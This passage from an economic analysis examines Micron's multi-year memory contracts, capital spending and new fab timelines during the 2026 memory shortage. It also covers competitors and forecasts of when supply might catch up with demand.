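If the customer keeps its promise, the company has to return the deposit, so the deposit serves only as a cheap loan until then. If the company holds $3 billion for four years, pays no interest on it and would otherwise have borrowed at 5%, it saves about $600 million. The deposit matters more if the customer defaults, because it then covers $3 billion of a $5 billion shortfall.

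In exchange, the company accepts a price ceiling. If demand stays strong and prices rise another 20%, it sells half of its output for $1 billion a year less than it could have, or $5 billion over the life of the contract. Micron was already giving up revenue this way by the autumn. Prices had risen since the second quarter, and it was demanding more in new agreements than in those it had signed by June.

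The 60% floor is a guess, since Micron hasn't published its floors. Mehrotra said the floors would give gross margins well above the peak of any earlier cycle. Krish Sankar, an analyst at TD Cowen, put that peak at about 62%. In the quarter to May 2026, memory that Micron sold for $100 cost it about $15 to make. At that cost, a $50 floor would give a 70% margin and a $60 floor would give 75%. If the real floors are near the bottom of that range, the market price would have to halve before they protected Micron.

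### Would customers keep paying in a slump?

Memory makers also had long-term agreements with customers before the 2022–23 slump, but these evidently gave them little protection when shipments and prices fell together. In March 2026, Mehrotra said the new contracts differed from earlier ones because they had "specific commitments over a multi-year time horizon" (MarketBeat, 2026), which implies that the older agreements were closer to statements of intent.

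The new contracts have much stronger terms, but no slump has tested them. Customers would be most tempted to get out of them when prices were far below the floor, which is also when the floor would be most valuable to Micron. According to Bernstein, DRAM prices rose about 660% in the year to June 2026, to 7.6 times their earlier level. If prices fell back to where they started, a customer with a floor at 60% of the June price would be paying more than four times as much as a competitor without a contract. Even if contract prices had risen only half as far, a phone or computer maker would struggle to absorb the difference.

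A large customer could get relief without breaking its contract. It could offer to extend the agreement by two years in return for a lower floor, or threaten to give its next big order to Samsung. Micron could refuse and go to court, but it would be suing a company it hoped to supply for decades. Micron has already agreed to extend two contracts by a year, although those customers wanted more supply. Some renegotiation seems likely in a deep slump. Even so, a customer with a binding contract has to offer something to change the terms and can't simply stop buying, as it could if it bought quarter by quarter.

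Even when a court enforces a long-term contract, the supplier can collect only what the customer is able to pay. Solar-panel makers were in a similar position in the 2000s, when many signed long take-or-pay contracts during a shortage of polysilicon, the material used to make solar cells, and then prices collapsed. A subsidiary of Germany's SolarWorld stopped buying from Hemlock Semiconductor, a Michigan supplier. Hemlock sued and won a judgment of about $793 million in 2016, but SolarWorld filed for insolvency the next year.

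Deposits and letters of credit reduce this risk but don't remove it. Micron's $32 billion covers about a fifth of its $150 billion in minimum revenue. The protection improves over time because the amount the customer still owes shrinks before Micron returns most of the deposit. If a customer buys the same amount each year and gets its deposit back evenly over the second half of the contract, a deposit equal to 20% of the contract's value at the start equals 40% of the remaining value halfway through.

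Micron depends on its customers' finances for the rest. Four of the June agreements were with very large customers. Micron's managers said the signers included hyperscalers, which are far stronger financially than SolarWorld was. But a sharp fall in AI spending would hurt many of Micron's data-centre customers at the same time, so Micron couldn't count on some customers to buy what others had cancelled.

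### How much remains exposed to market prices

Most of Micron's revenue is still outside these contracts. In September, Micron expected them to cover just over 35% of its revenue to 2030. About three-quarters of that revenue has a defined price framework, and prices for the rest follow the market.

| Type of sale | Approximate share of expected revenue to 2030 |
|---|---|
| Multi-year contract with a defined price framework, usually a band | 26% |
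| Multi-year contract at market prices | 9% |
| No multi-year contract | 65% |

So nearly three-quarters of revenue would fall with the market from the first day of a slump, and much of the remainder would fall until it reached the floor. Micron eventually wants contracts to cover half of its revenue or more, with fixed prices or ceilings on about 40%. That would still leave about 60% without that kind of price protection. (Customers had also committed to take most of Micron's 2027 output, but that doesn't guarantee its price or any sales after that year.)

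Timothy Arcuri, an analyst at UBS, noted on the June call that the $100 billion minimum came to only about $20 billion a year, when Micron had just forecast revenue of $50 billion for a single quarter. By the end of September, the minimum had risen to roughly $35 billion a year. That was more than twice Micron's revenue in the slump year of 2023, and more than the roughly $25 billion it spent making its products in fiscal 2026. With that much guaranteed income, Micron would be unlikely to repeat its 2023 losses, provided its customers paid. But the minimum wouldn't come close to covering its investment plans, which included $25 billion of capital expenditure in the first half of fiscal 2027 alone.

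Contracts can also make a slump worse for the output they don't cover. Suppose makers have contracts for 70 of every 100 units they produce, and customers' needs fall to 90. The customers have to take the 70 they promised to buy, so they need only 20 more, but the makers have 30 left to sell. A third of the uncontracted output has no buyer, although total demand is only 10% below supply. Customers with more contracted memory than they need might resell it, which would push market prices down further.

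The makers with the fewest contracts would suffer most from a surplus. Each maker therefore has a reason to sign customers before its rivals do, even though the contracts don't reduce the industry's total surplus.

### Did the contracts lead to more building?

Mehrotra said in June that the agreements gave Micron "greater confidence" in its capital spending and research. In September, as 鲍 reported, Murphy attributed the planned increase in capital spending to what the contracts showed about future demand and to the long lead times for new fabs.

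Multi-year contracts can't explain why Micron started to expand, but they may well have helped it decide to spend much more in 2027. Micron raised its spending plan to about $20 billion in December 2025, before it had signed any of these contracts, and to more than $25 billion in March, when it had signed one. It could also have met its early commitments largely from existing fabs, since the June agreements covered only about 20% of its DRAM volume and a third of its NAND.

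The money from deposits was probably a minor consideration. Micron generated $33.2 billion of free cash flow in the quarter to early September, slightly more than all the financial commitments its customers had made. But it lacked certainty about demand several years ahead.

The agreements protect a new fab against a slump less than their five-year terms suggest. A fab that Micron started in 2026 would produce little before 2029, so a contract ending in 2030 would cover only its first year or two of substantial output. In the worked example, a contract covering all five of the fab's years reduces the loss in a slump from $15 billion to $10 billion, but one covering only the first two reduces it to $13 billion. Micron's New York fab isn't due to produce its first wafers until 2030, when many of the largest agreements end. Goeckeler complained that customers wouldn't commit for the ten years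 over which Sandisk judged an investment, and five-year contracts cover only about half of that period.

The contracts also favour building because they reduce the revenue a large maker loses on its existing sales when its new output lowers prices. That loss was $2 billion a year in the earlier example, and it would fall to $1.5 billion if a quarter of those sales had fixed prices. A price band has the same effect while the market price is well above the ceiling, because a small fall in the market price then leaves the contract price unchanged.

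Sandisk would not expand without commitments from customers. It left its capital plans unchanged in January 2026 while it waited for them, and it said on an earnings call quoted by Stock Alarm that it would keep designing its supply plans around predictable long-term demand. By June, Sadana said, Micron's customers wanted to sign for more memory than the company would promise, and its negotiators spent much of their time explaining that "this is all we can do in this timeframe". If so, a lack of binding commitments was no longer limiting Micron's output.

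## How much new capacity had been committed by the end of 2026?

Memory makers committed far more money during 2026 than they had planned in January, but little of it could produce chips before 2028. Early in the year Ben Bajarin of the research firm Creative Strategies told Tom's Hardware that "everybody's very concerned about overcapacity". At the time, Micron planned to spend about $20 billion on buildings and equipment in its whole fiscal year, but by October it planned to spend $25 billion in six months.

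### Micron's spending

Micron raised its forecast for fiscal 2026 capital spending to more than $25 billion in March and to about $27 billion in June. 鲍 reports that its operations generated $89.7 billion that year and that $62.3 billion was left after capital spending, which implies that Micron spent $27.4 billion. Quarterly spending rose from about $4.5 billion in the first quarter to $10.8 billion in the last.

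Cleanroom space accounted for most of the increase announced in March. Micron said the largest part was the Tongluo fab in Taiwan, followed by construction in the United States. Buying Tongluo gave Micron more room for DRAM but added nothing to the world's total cleanroom space, because the fab had belonged to another chip maker. But by June, Micron had started building a second cleanroom there, about as large as the first.

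Micron intends to spend more in the second half of fiscal 2027 than the $25 billion planned for the first half, and most of the increase will go to new fab buildings rather than machines, according to 钛媒体's *美光科技：2027财年上半年资本支出约为250亿美元，下半年将更高*. *美光：2027年近半资本开支盖厂房，位元供给增速仍只有20%出头* (李, 2026) reports from a UBS conference that analysts expected about $55 billion for the full year, twice the fiscal 2026 figure.

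Construction was about a third of Micron's capital expenditure in fiscal 2026, and the company expects it to be nearly half in fiscal 2027. If the analysts' total is right, construction spending would rise from about $9 billion to $27 billion, and equipment spending from about $18 billion to $28 billion. In March Micron had said only that construction spending would grow by more than $10 billion.

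Yet this higher spending was a much smaller share of revenue than before the boom. Micron's capital expenditure in the table is net of government contributions. Micron's *Record fiscal Q4 and full-year revenue driven by AI data center growth* (2025) gives the fiscal 2025 figure, and Evertiq's *Memory boom* (2026) gives the fiscal 2026 revenue.

| Period | Capital expenditure | Revenue | Capital intensity |
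|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2023 (slump) | $7.0 billion | $15.5 billion | 45% |
| Fiscal 2025 | $13.8 billion | $37.4 billion | 37% |
| Fiscal 2026 | $27.4 billion | $133.2 billion | 21% |
| First half of fiscal 2027 (planned) | $25 billion | $123 billion, if the second quarter matches the forecast for the first | 20% |

Micron's capital spending doubled in fiscal 2026, but its revenue more than tripled, so its capital intensity (capital spending as a share of revenue) fell by almost half. Capital intensity alone is a misleading measure of restraint, because it was lowest in 2026 and highest in 2023, when Micron was cutting production and cancelling equipment orders.

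Removing the price increases gives a better idea of how much Micron was building. If it had sold 20% more bits in fiscal 2026 at fiscal 2025's average prices, its revenue would have been about $45 billion, and capital expenditure would have taken 61% of it. If it then sold another 22% more bits in fiscal 2027, revenue at those prices would be about $55 billion, and the capital expenditure that analysts expect would take all of it. Micron's adjusted gross margin in fiscal 2025 was 41%, so those were not slump prices. The company is making an investment that it could not pay for out of revenue at fiscal 2025 prices, although it has enough cash to survive a bad year or two.

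### What remained of Micron's restraint

Micron still promised to "remain disciplined" on the *Q3 2026 Micron Technology Inc Earnings Call*, and some of its plans fit that description. Its managers told the UBS conference that they aimed to keep the company's share of the industry's bits stable, even though Micron could try to take share from its rivals with gross margins of 87% and more customers than it can supply. Micron also plans to put up the buildings first and install machines in stages as demand requires, so it has committed more firmly to cleanrooms than to output.

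Micron also isn't spending all it can. It raised its authorization for share buybacks to $35 billion, more than it spent on capital projects in fiscal 2026. In June it had said it would return more money to shareholders from 9 December, the second anniversary of its CHIPS Act subsidy agreements, and eventually return all its excess cash. A lack of money therefore wasn't the reason it didn't build more fabs, though shortages of skilled workers and other physical limits may have prevented it from doing so.

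Micron's largest investment figure of 2026 is the least informative about its short-term plans. In July the company raised its planned investment in US fabs and technology to more than $250 billion through 2035 (Chen, 2026, *Micron commits $250 billion to US chip buildout*). Its long-term goal is to make 40% of its DRAM in the United States. In an interview, chief executive Sanjay Mehrotra linked the plan to a deep shortage (Moriarty, 2026, *Micron CEO says AI boom drives 'unprecedented' memory demand*). But the total comes to roughly $25 billion a year, covers technology as well as factories, and includes fabs that Micron had already announced. Micron can also delay the later fabs, as it did with its first Idaho fab after 2022.

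Micron also changed course slightly on older products and began making DDR4 on a more modern process at its fab in Manassas, Virginia, for car, medical, industrial and defence customers. This helps some of the buyers hurt most by the industry's move away from DDR4, but it adds little to total supply.

### When the new fabs should open

By January 2026, the makers had already planned most of the large fabs due to open by 2028. The table lists the main projects. Micron's dates come from Evertiq and the June earnings call.

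| Project | Product | Planned before January 2026? | First output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micron, Tongluo (existing building) | DRAM | No | Meaningful shipments in mid-2027 |
| Micron, first Idaho fab | DRAM | Yes | Mid-2027 |
| SK Hynix, Yongin | DRAM | Yes | From 2028 |
| Samsung, fifth Pyeongtaek fab | DRAM | Yes | 2028 |
| Micron, Hiroshima expansion | DRAM | Yes | Second half of 2028 |
| Micron, new Singapore fab | NAND | No | Second half of 2028 |
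| Micron, second Idaho fab | DRAM | Yes | Late 2028 |
| Micron, first New York fab | DRAM | Yes | 2030 |

The Hiroshima date may be optimistic, because the head of Micron's Japanese subsidiary said the company would move in equipment in the second half of 2028.

SK Hynix approved 9.4 trillion won for its first fab in Yongin, south of Seoul, in July 2024. At the time, it expected to finish the building in May 2027. Installing machines and increasing production takes most of another year, so the first large quantities of chips should arrive in 2028. According to CSIS's *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch*, SK Hynix's new plants in South Korea and the United States are unlikely to ease shortages before late 2027. SK Hynix's smaller M15X fab in Cheongju could help sooner. The company revived that project in April 2024 and began installing equipment in late 2025, mainly to make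 HBM.

Samsung's fifth fab at Pyeongtaek is probably the clearest case of a memory maker easing its restraint on new capacity. The company had slowed the project when demand was weak, but in November 2025 it said it would resume construction and start production in 2028. If it had kept building, some of that capacity might have been available during the shortage.

In October 2026, Wang reported that both companies were increasing their investment. SK Hynix's target for 2026 was about 30% of revenue, well above Micron's 21%, though a target set as a share of revenue does little to limit spending when prices are soaring. Samsung's past figures can also mislead. Its chip division spent 48.4 trillion won on capital projects in 2023, or 73% of its 66.6 trillion won in revenue. The share was that high because Samsung kept investing while its revenue collapsed, not because it was planning for a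 boom.

These projects look set to add only modestly to supply relative to their cost. Evertiq reports that Micron expects the industry's DRAM shipments to grow by a low-20s percentage in both 2027 and 2028. At 22% a year, the industry would ship 49% more bits in 2028 than in 2026 (1.22² = 1.49). That annual rate is only somewhat higher than the mid-teens growth in demand that Micron considered normal in 2025. Most of the extra money will affect output only from 2029. HBM and some new types of memory for phones and servers also need more silicon per bit, which will offset part of the gain from the new buildings.

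### Sandisk and Kioxia

Sandisk had been waiting for multi-year customer commitments before changing its capital plans. It had them by August 2026, when press reports described a $31 billion expansion of flash production by Sandisk and its manufacturing partner, Kioxia.

That would be a very large commitment for Sandisk. If the two companies carried out the whole project through their joint ventures and split the cost evenly, Sandisk's half would be $15.5 billion. Over five years, that is $3.1 billion a year, or about a quarter of Sandisk's annualized revenue based on the quarter that ended in early January 2026. At summer 2026 prices, it would be a much smaller share of revenue. The ventures might also cover some of the cost from their own cash flow, which would reduce Sandisk's direct contribution.

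Before the August expansion, higher prices had been lowering Sandisk's capital intensity, as they had at Micron. The expansion could raise it again, especially if flash prices fall before the new lines open.

A flash fab started in late 2026 is unlikely to relieve the current shortage. Micron broke ground on its Singapore NAND fab early in 2026 and expects the first wafers in the second half of 2028, about two and a half years later. At the same pace, a fab that Kioxia started building after August 2026 would produce its first wafers in 2029. Kioxia could install machines sooner in its existing buildings. It opened a second fab at its Kitakami site in September 2025 and could equip it in stages.

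The order of events supports Sandisk's claim that contracts would influence its investment. But flash prices also rose enormously between January and August, and either the contracts or the higher prices could have persuaded the company to expand. Kioxia also had to agree, and its incentives aren't identical to Sandisk's because it sells its half of the output to its own customers.

### China's memory makers

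CXMT, which makes DRAM, and Yangtze Memory (YMTC), which makes NAND flash, were expanding faster than most of their foreign rivals. CXMT had money to spend from its July share listing, and YMTC's three new fabs were due to more than double its capacity by the end of 2027.

State-owned funds hold large stakes in both companies, and the Chinese government wants the country to depend less on imported chips. A state-backed maker can therefore reasonably build a fab that a private company would reject. In the earlier example, a $20 billion fab made a profit of $15 billion if demand stayed strong and lost $10 billion in a slump. A private company that ignored the effect on its existing sales would build if it thought a slump was less than 60% likely. Suppose that the government also considers a domestic supply of memory worth S billion dollars over the fab's life. The break-even probability becomes

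p = (15 + S) ÷ 25

If S is $5 billion, the fab is worth building unless a slump is more than 80% likely. If S is $10 billion, it is worth building even if a slump is certain. Government support can also keep a loss-making company in business through a slump, so rivals can't count on driving it out of the market.

The Chinese companies still care about profit. CXMT has been making plenty of money, and its new public shareholders will want that to continue. It has little reason to undercut its rivals by much during a shortage, since it can sell whatever it makes. The difference in attitude would matter more in a slump, when Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron would want to cut output and a state-backed company might keep expanding.

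Trade restrictions limit the Chinese makers mainly by restricting the equipment they can buy. In October 2022 the US government restricted sales of American chip-making tools to Chinese factories making DRAM at 18 nanometres or below, or flash with 128 or more layers. Two months later it added YMTC to its trade blacklist. The Dutch government has not let ASML sell its extreme ultraviolet machines in China. A DRAM maker can work around that by using older lithography machines several times on the same layer, but this takes longer and creates more chances for defects. CXMT therefore needs more wafers and machines than its rivals to produce the same number of advanced chips.

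Other restrictions discourage customers. From December 2027, a US law passed in 2022 will stop federal agencies from buying many products that contain CXMT or YMTC chips, so computer makers that sell to the government have good reason to avoid both suppliers. Chinese output can still relieve shortages for companies that don't buy Chinese chips. If a Chinese phone maker switches 10 million chips a year from Samsung to CXMT, Samsung has 10 million more to sell to an American company that can't buy from CXMT. This effect would end only once CXMT had replaced nearly all the foreign memory that its potential customers could do without.

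The effect on DRAM should be limited for the next two years. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make more than 90% of the world's supply, so even if every other maker doubled its output, total supply would rise by less than 10%. The effect on flash could be greater. If YMTC makes a tenth of the world's flash and doubles its output by the end of 2027, it will add about 10% to total supply. That is only half a year's growth at the industry's 2026 rate, but it would arrive before Micron's Singapore fab and most of any new capacity from Kioxia.

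### Will the shortage last until 2030?

Micron gave the most specific forecast of a lasting shortage. It expected the market to be tighter in 2027 and 2028 than in 2026, and could not say when supply would catch up. It assumed that new cleanrooms would open slowly, HBM would keep taking more wafers, and customers would keep raising their requests. Samsung and SK Hynix also expected the shortage to last for years, because AI demand was surging and more complex manufacturing was delaying new capacity.

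All three have an interest in saying so. CSIS notes that suppliers and their shareholders benefit from the shortage, and a customer who expects scarcity will accept worse contract terms. But all three are also building factories, which would be foolish if they knew their forecasts were exaggerated. Micron's spending is therefore better evidence of what it believes than its statements are, although its decision to wait before buying all the machines weakens that evidence.

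Others expected an earlier turn. *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand* (Wang, 2026) reported that in July investors were reconsidering whether spending on AI data centres could lead to oversupply. It identified SK Hynix's Yongin site as a source of new supply from 2028. Investors who expect a glut assume that makers will complete their expansions roughly on time and that demand won't keep pace. Some of them profit if memory shares fall, as Michael Burry did when he bet against Micron, while others still own the shares and have the opposite interest. In September *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) also raised the risk of future overcapacity.

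Research firms sell forecasts to both buyers and sellers of memory, so they have less reason to favour either side, though they rely heavily on what the makers tell them. IDC (2026) expected the imbalance to last beyond 2027 in important parts of the market, but not indefinitely, and attributed the shortage partly to deliberate supply discipline. If that is right, the shortage could end sooner than construction schedules suggest, because makers can choose at any time to fill their cleanrooms faster. Sigmaintell's forecast of a possible downturn in 2029 depends more on a change in what AI customers need.

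The forecasts differ more about demand than supply. Suppose that in 2026 customers want 110 units of DRAM and makers can supply 100. Supply then grows 22% a year in 2027 and 2028, as Micron expects, and an assumed 25% a year after that as the newer fabs increase output. The table shows the shortfall as a share of demand.

| Annual growth in demand | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
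| 15% | 4% shortage | 2% surplus | 11% surplus | 21% surplus |
| 20% | 8% shortage | 6% shortage | 2% shortage | 2% surplus |
| 25% | 11% shortage | 13% shortage | 13% shortage | 13% shortage |

Micron's forecast of a tighter market in 2027 and 2028 holds only if demand grows faster than 22% a year. If demand growth returned to the mid-teens rate that the company had considered normal a year earlier, the shortage would be over in 2028.

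A serious DRAM glut in 2028 seems unlikely without a sharp slowdown in demand, because most of the new fabs will only be starting production that year. The risk of a glut is greater in 2029 and 2030, when Yongin, Pyeongtaek, Hiroshima and both Idaho fabs could all be increasing output. If prices weakened first, makers could install machines more slowly, which would reduce the surpluses in the table. But each maker would want its rivals to slow down instead, as in earlier slumps.

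HBM may soften the next downturn. TechInsights' *The Chip Insider* argues that memory is still cyclical, but less so than before because most HBM is not a commodity. A customer that has designed a processor around one supplier's HBM can't quickly switch to another's. But a maker that loses HBM orders can gradually move the wafers back to ordinary DRAM, which yields about three times as many bits per wafer, so a slump in HBM could spread to the rest of the market.

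NAND flash looked closer to a turning point than DRAM by the end of 2026. Micron's NAND prices had risen about 30% in the quarter to early September. At the UBS conference a few months later, its managers reported that DRAM prices were still rising slightly but NAND contract prices had slipped. The decline was too small to show a glut, and Micron's data-centre customers were still buying heavily. But it came two years before Micron's new NAND fab was due to open, and only a few months after the reports of Sandisk and Kioxia's $31 billion expansion.
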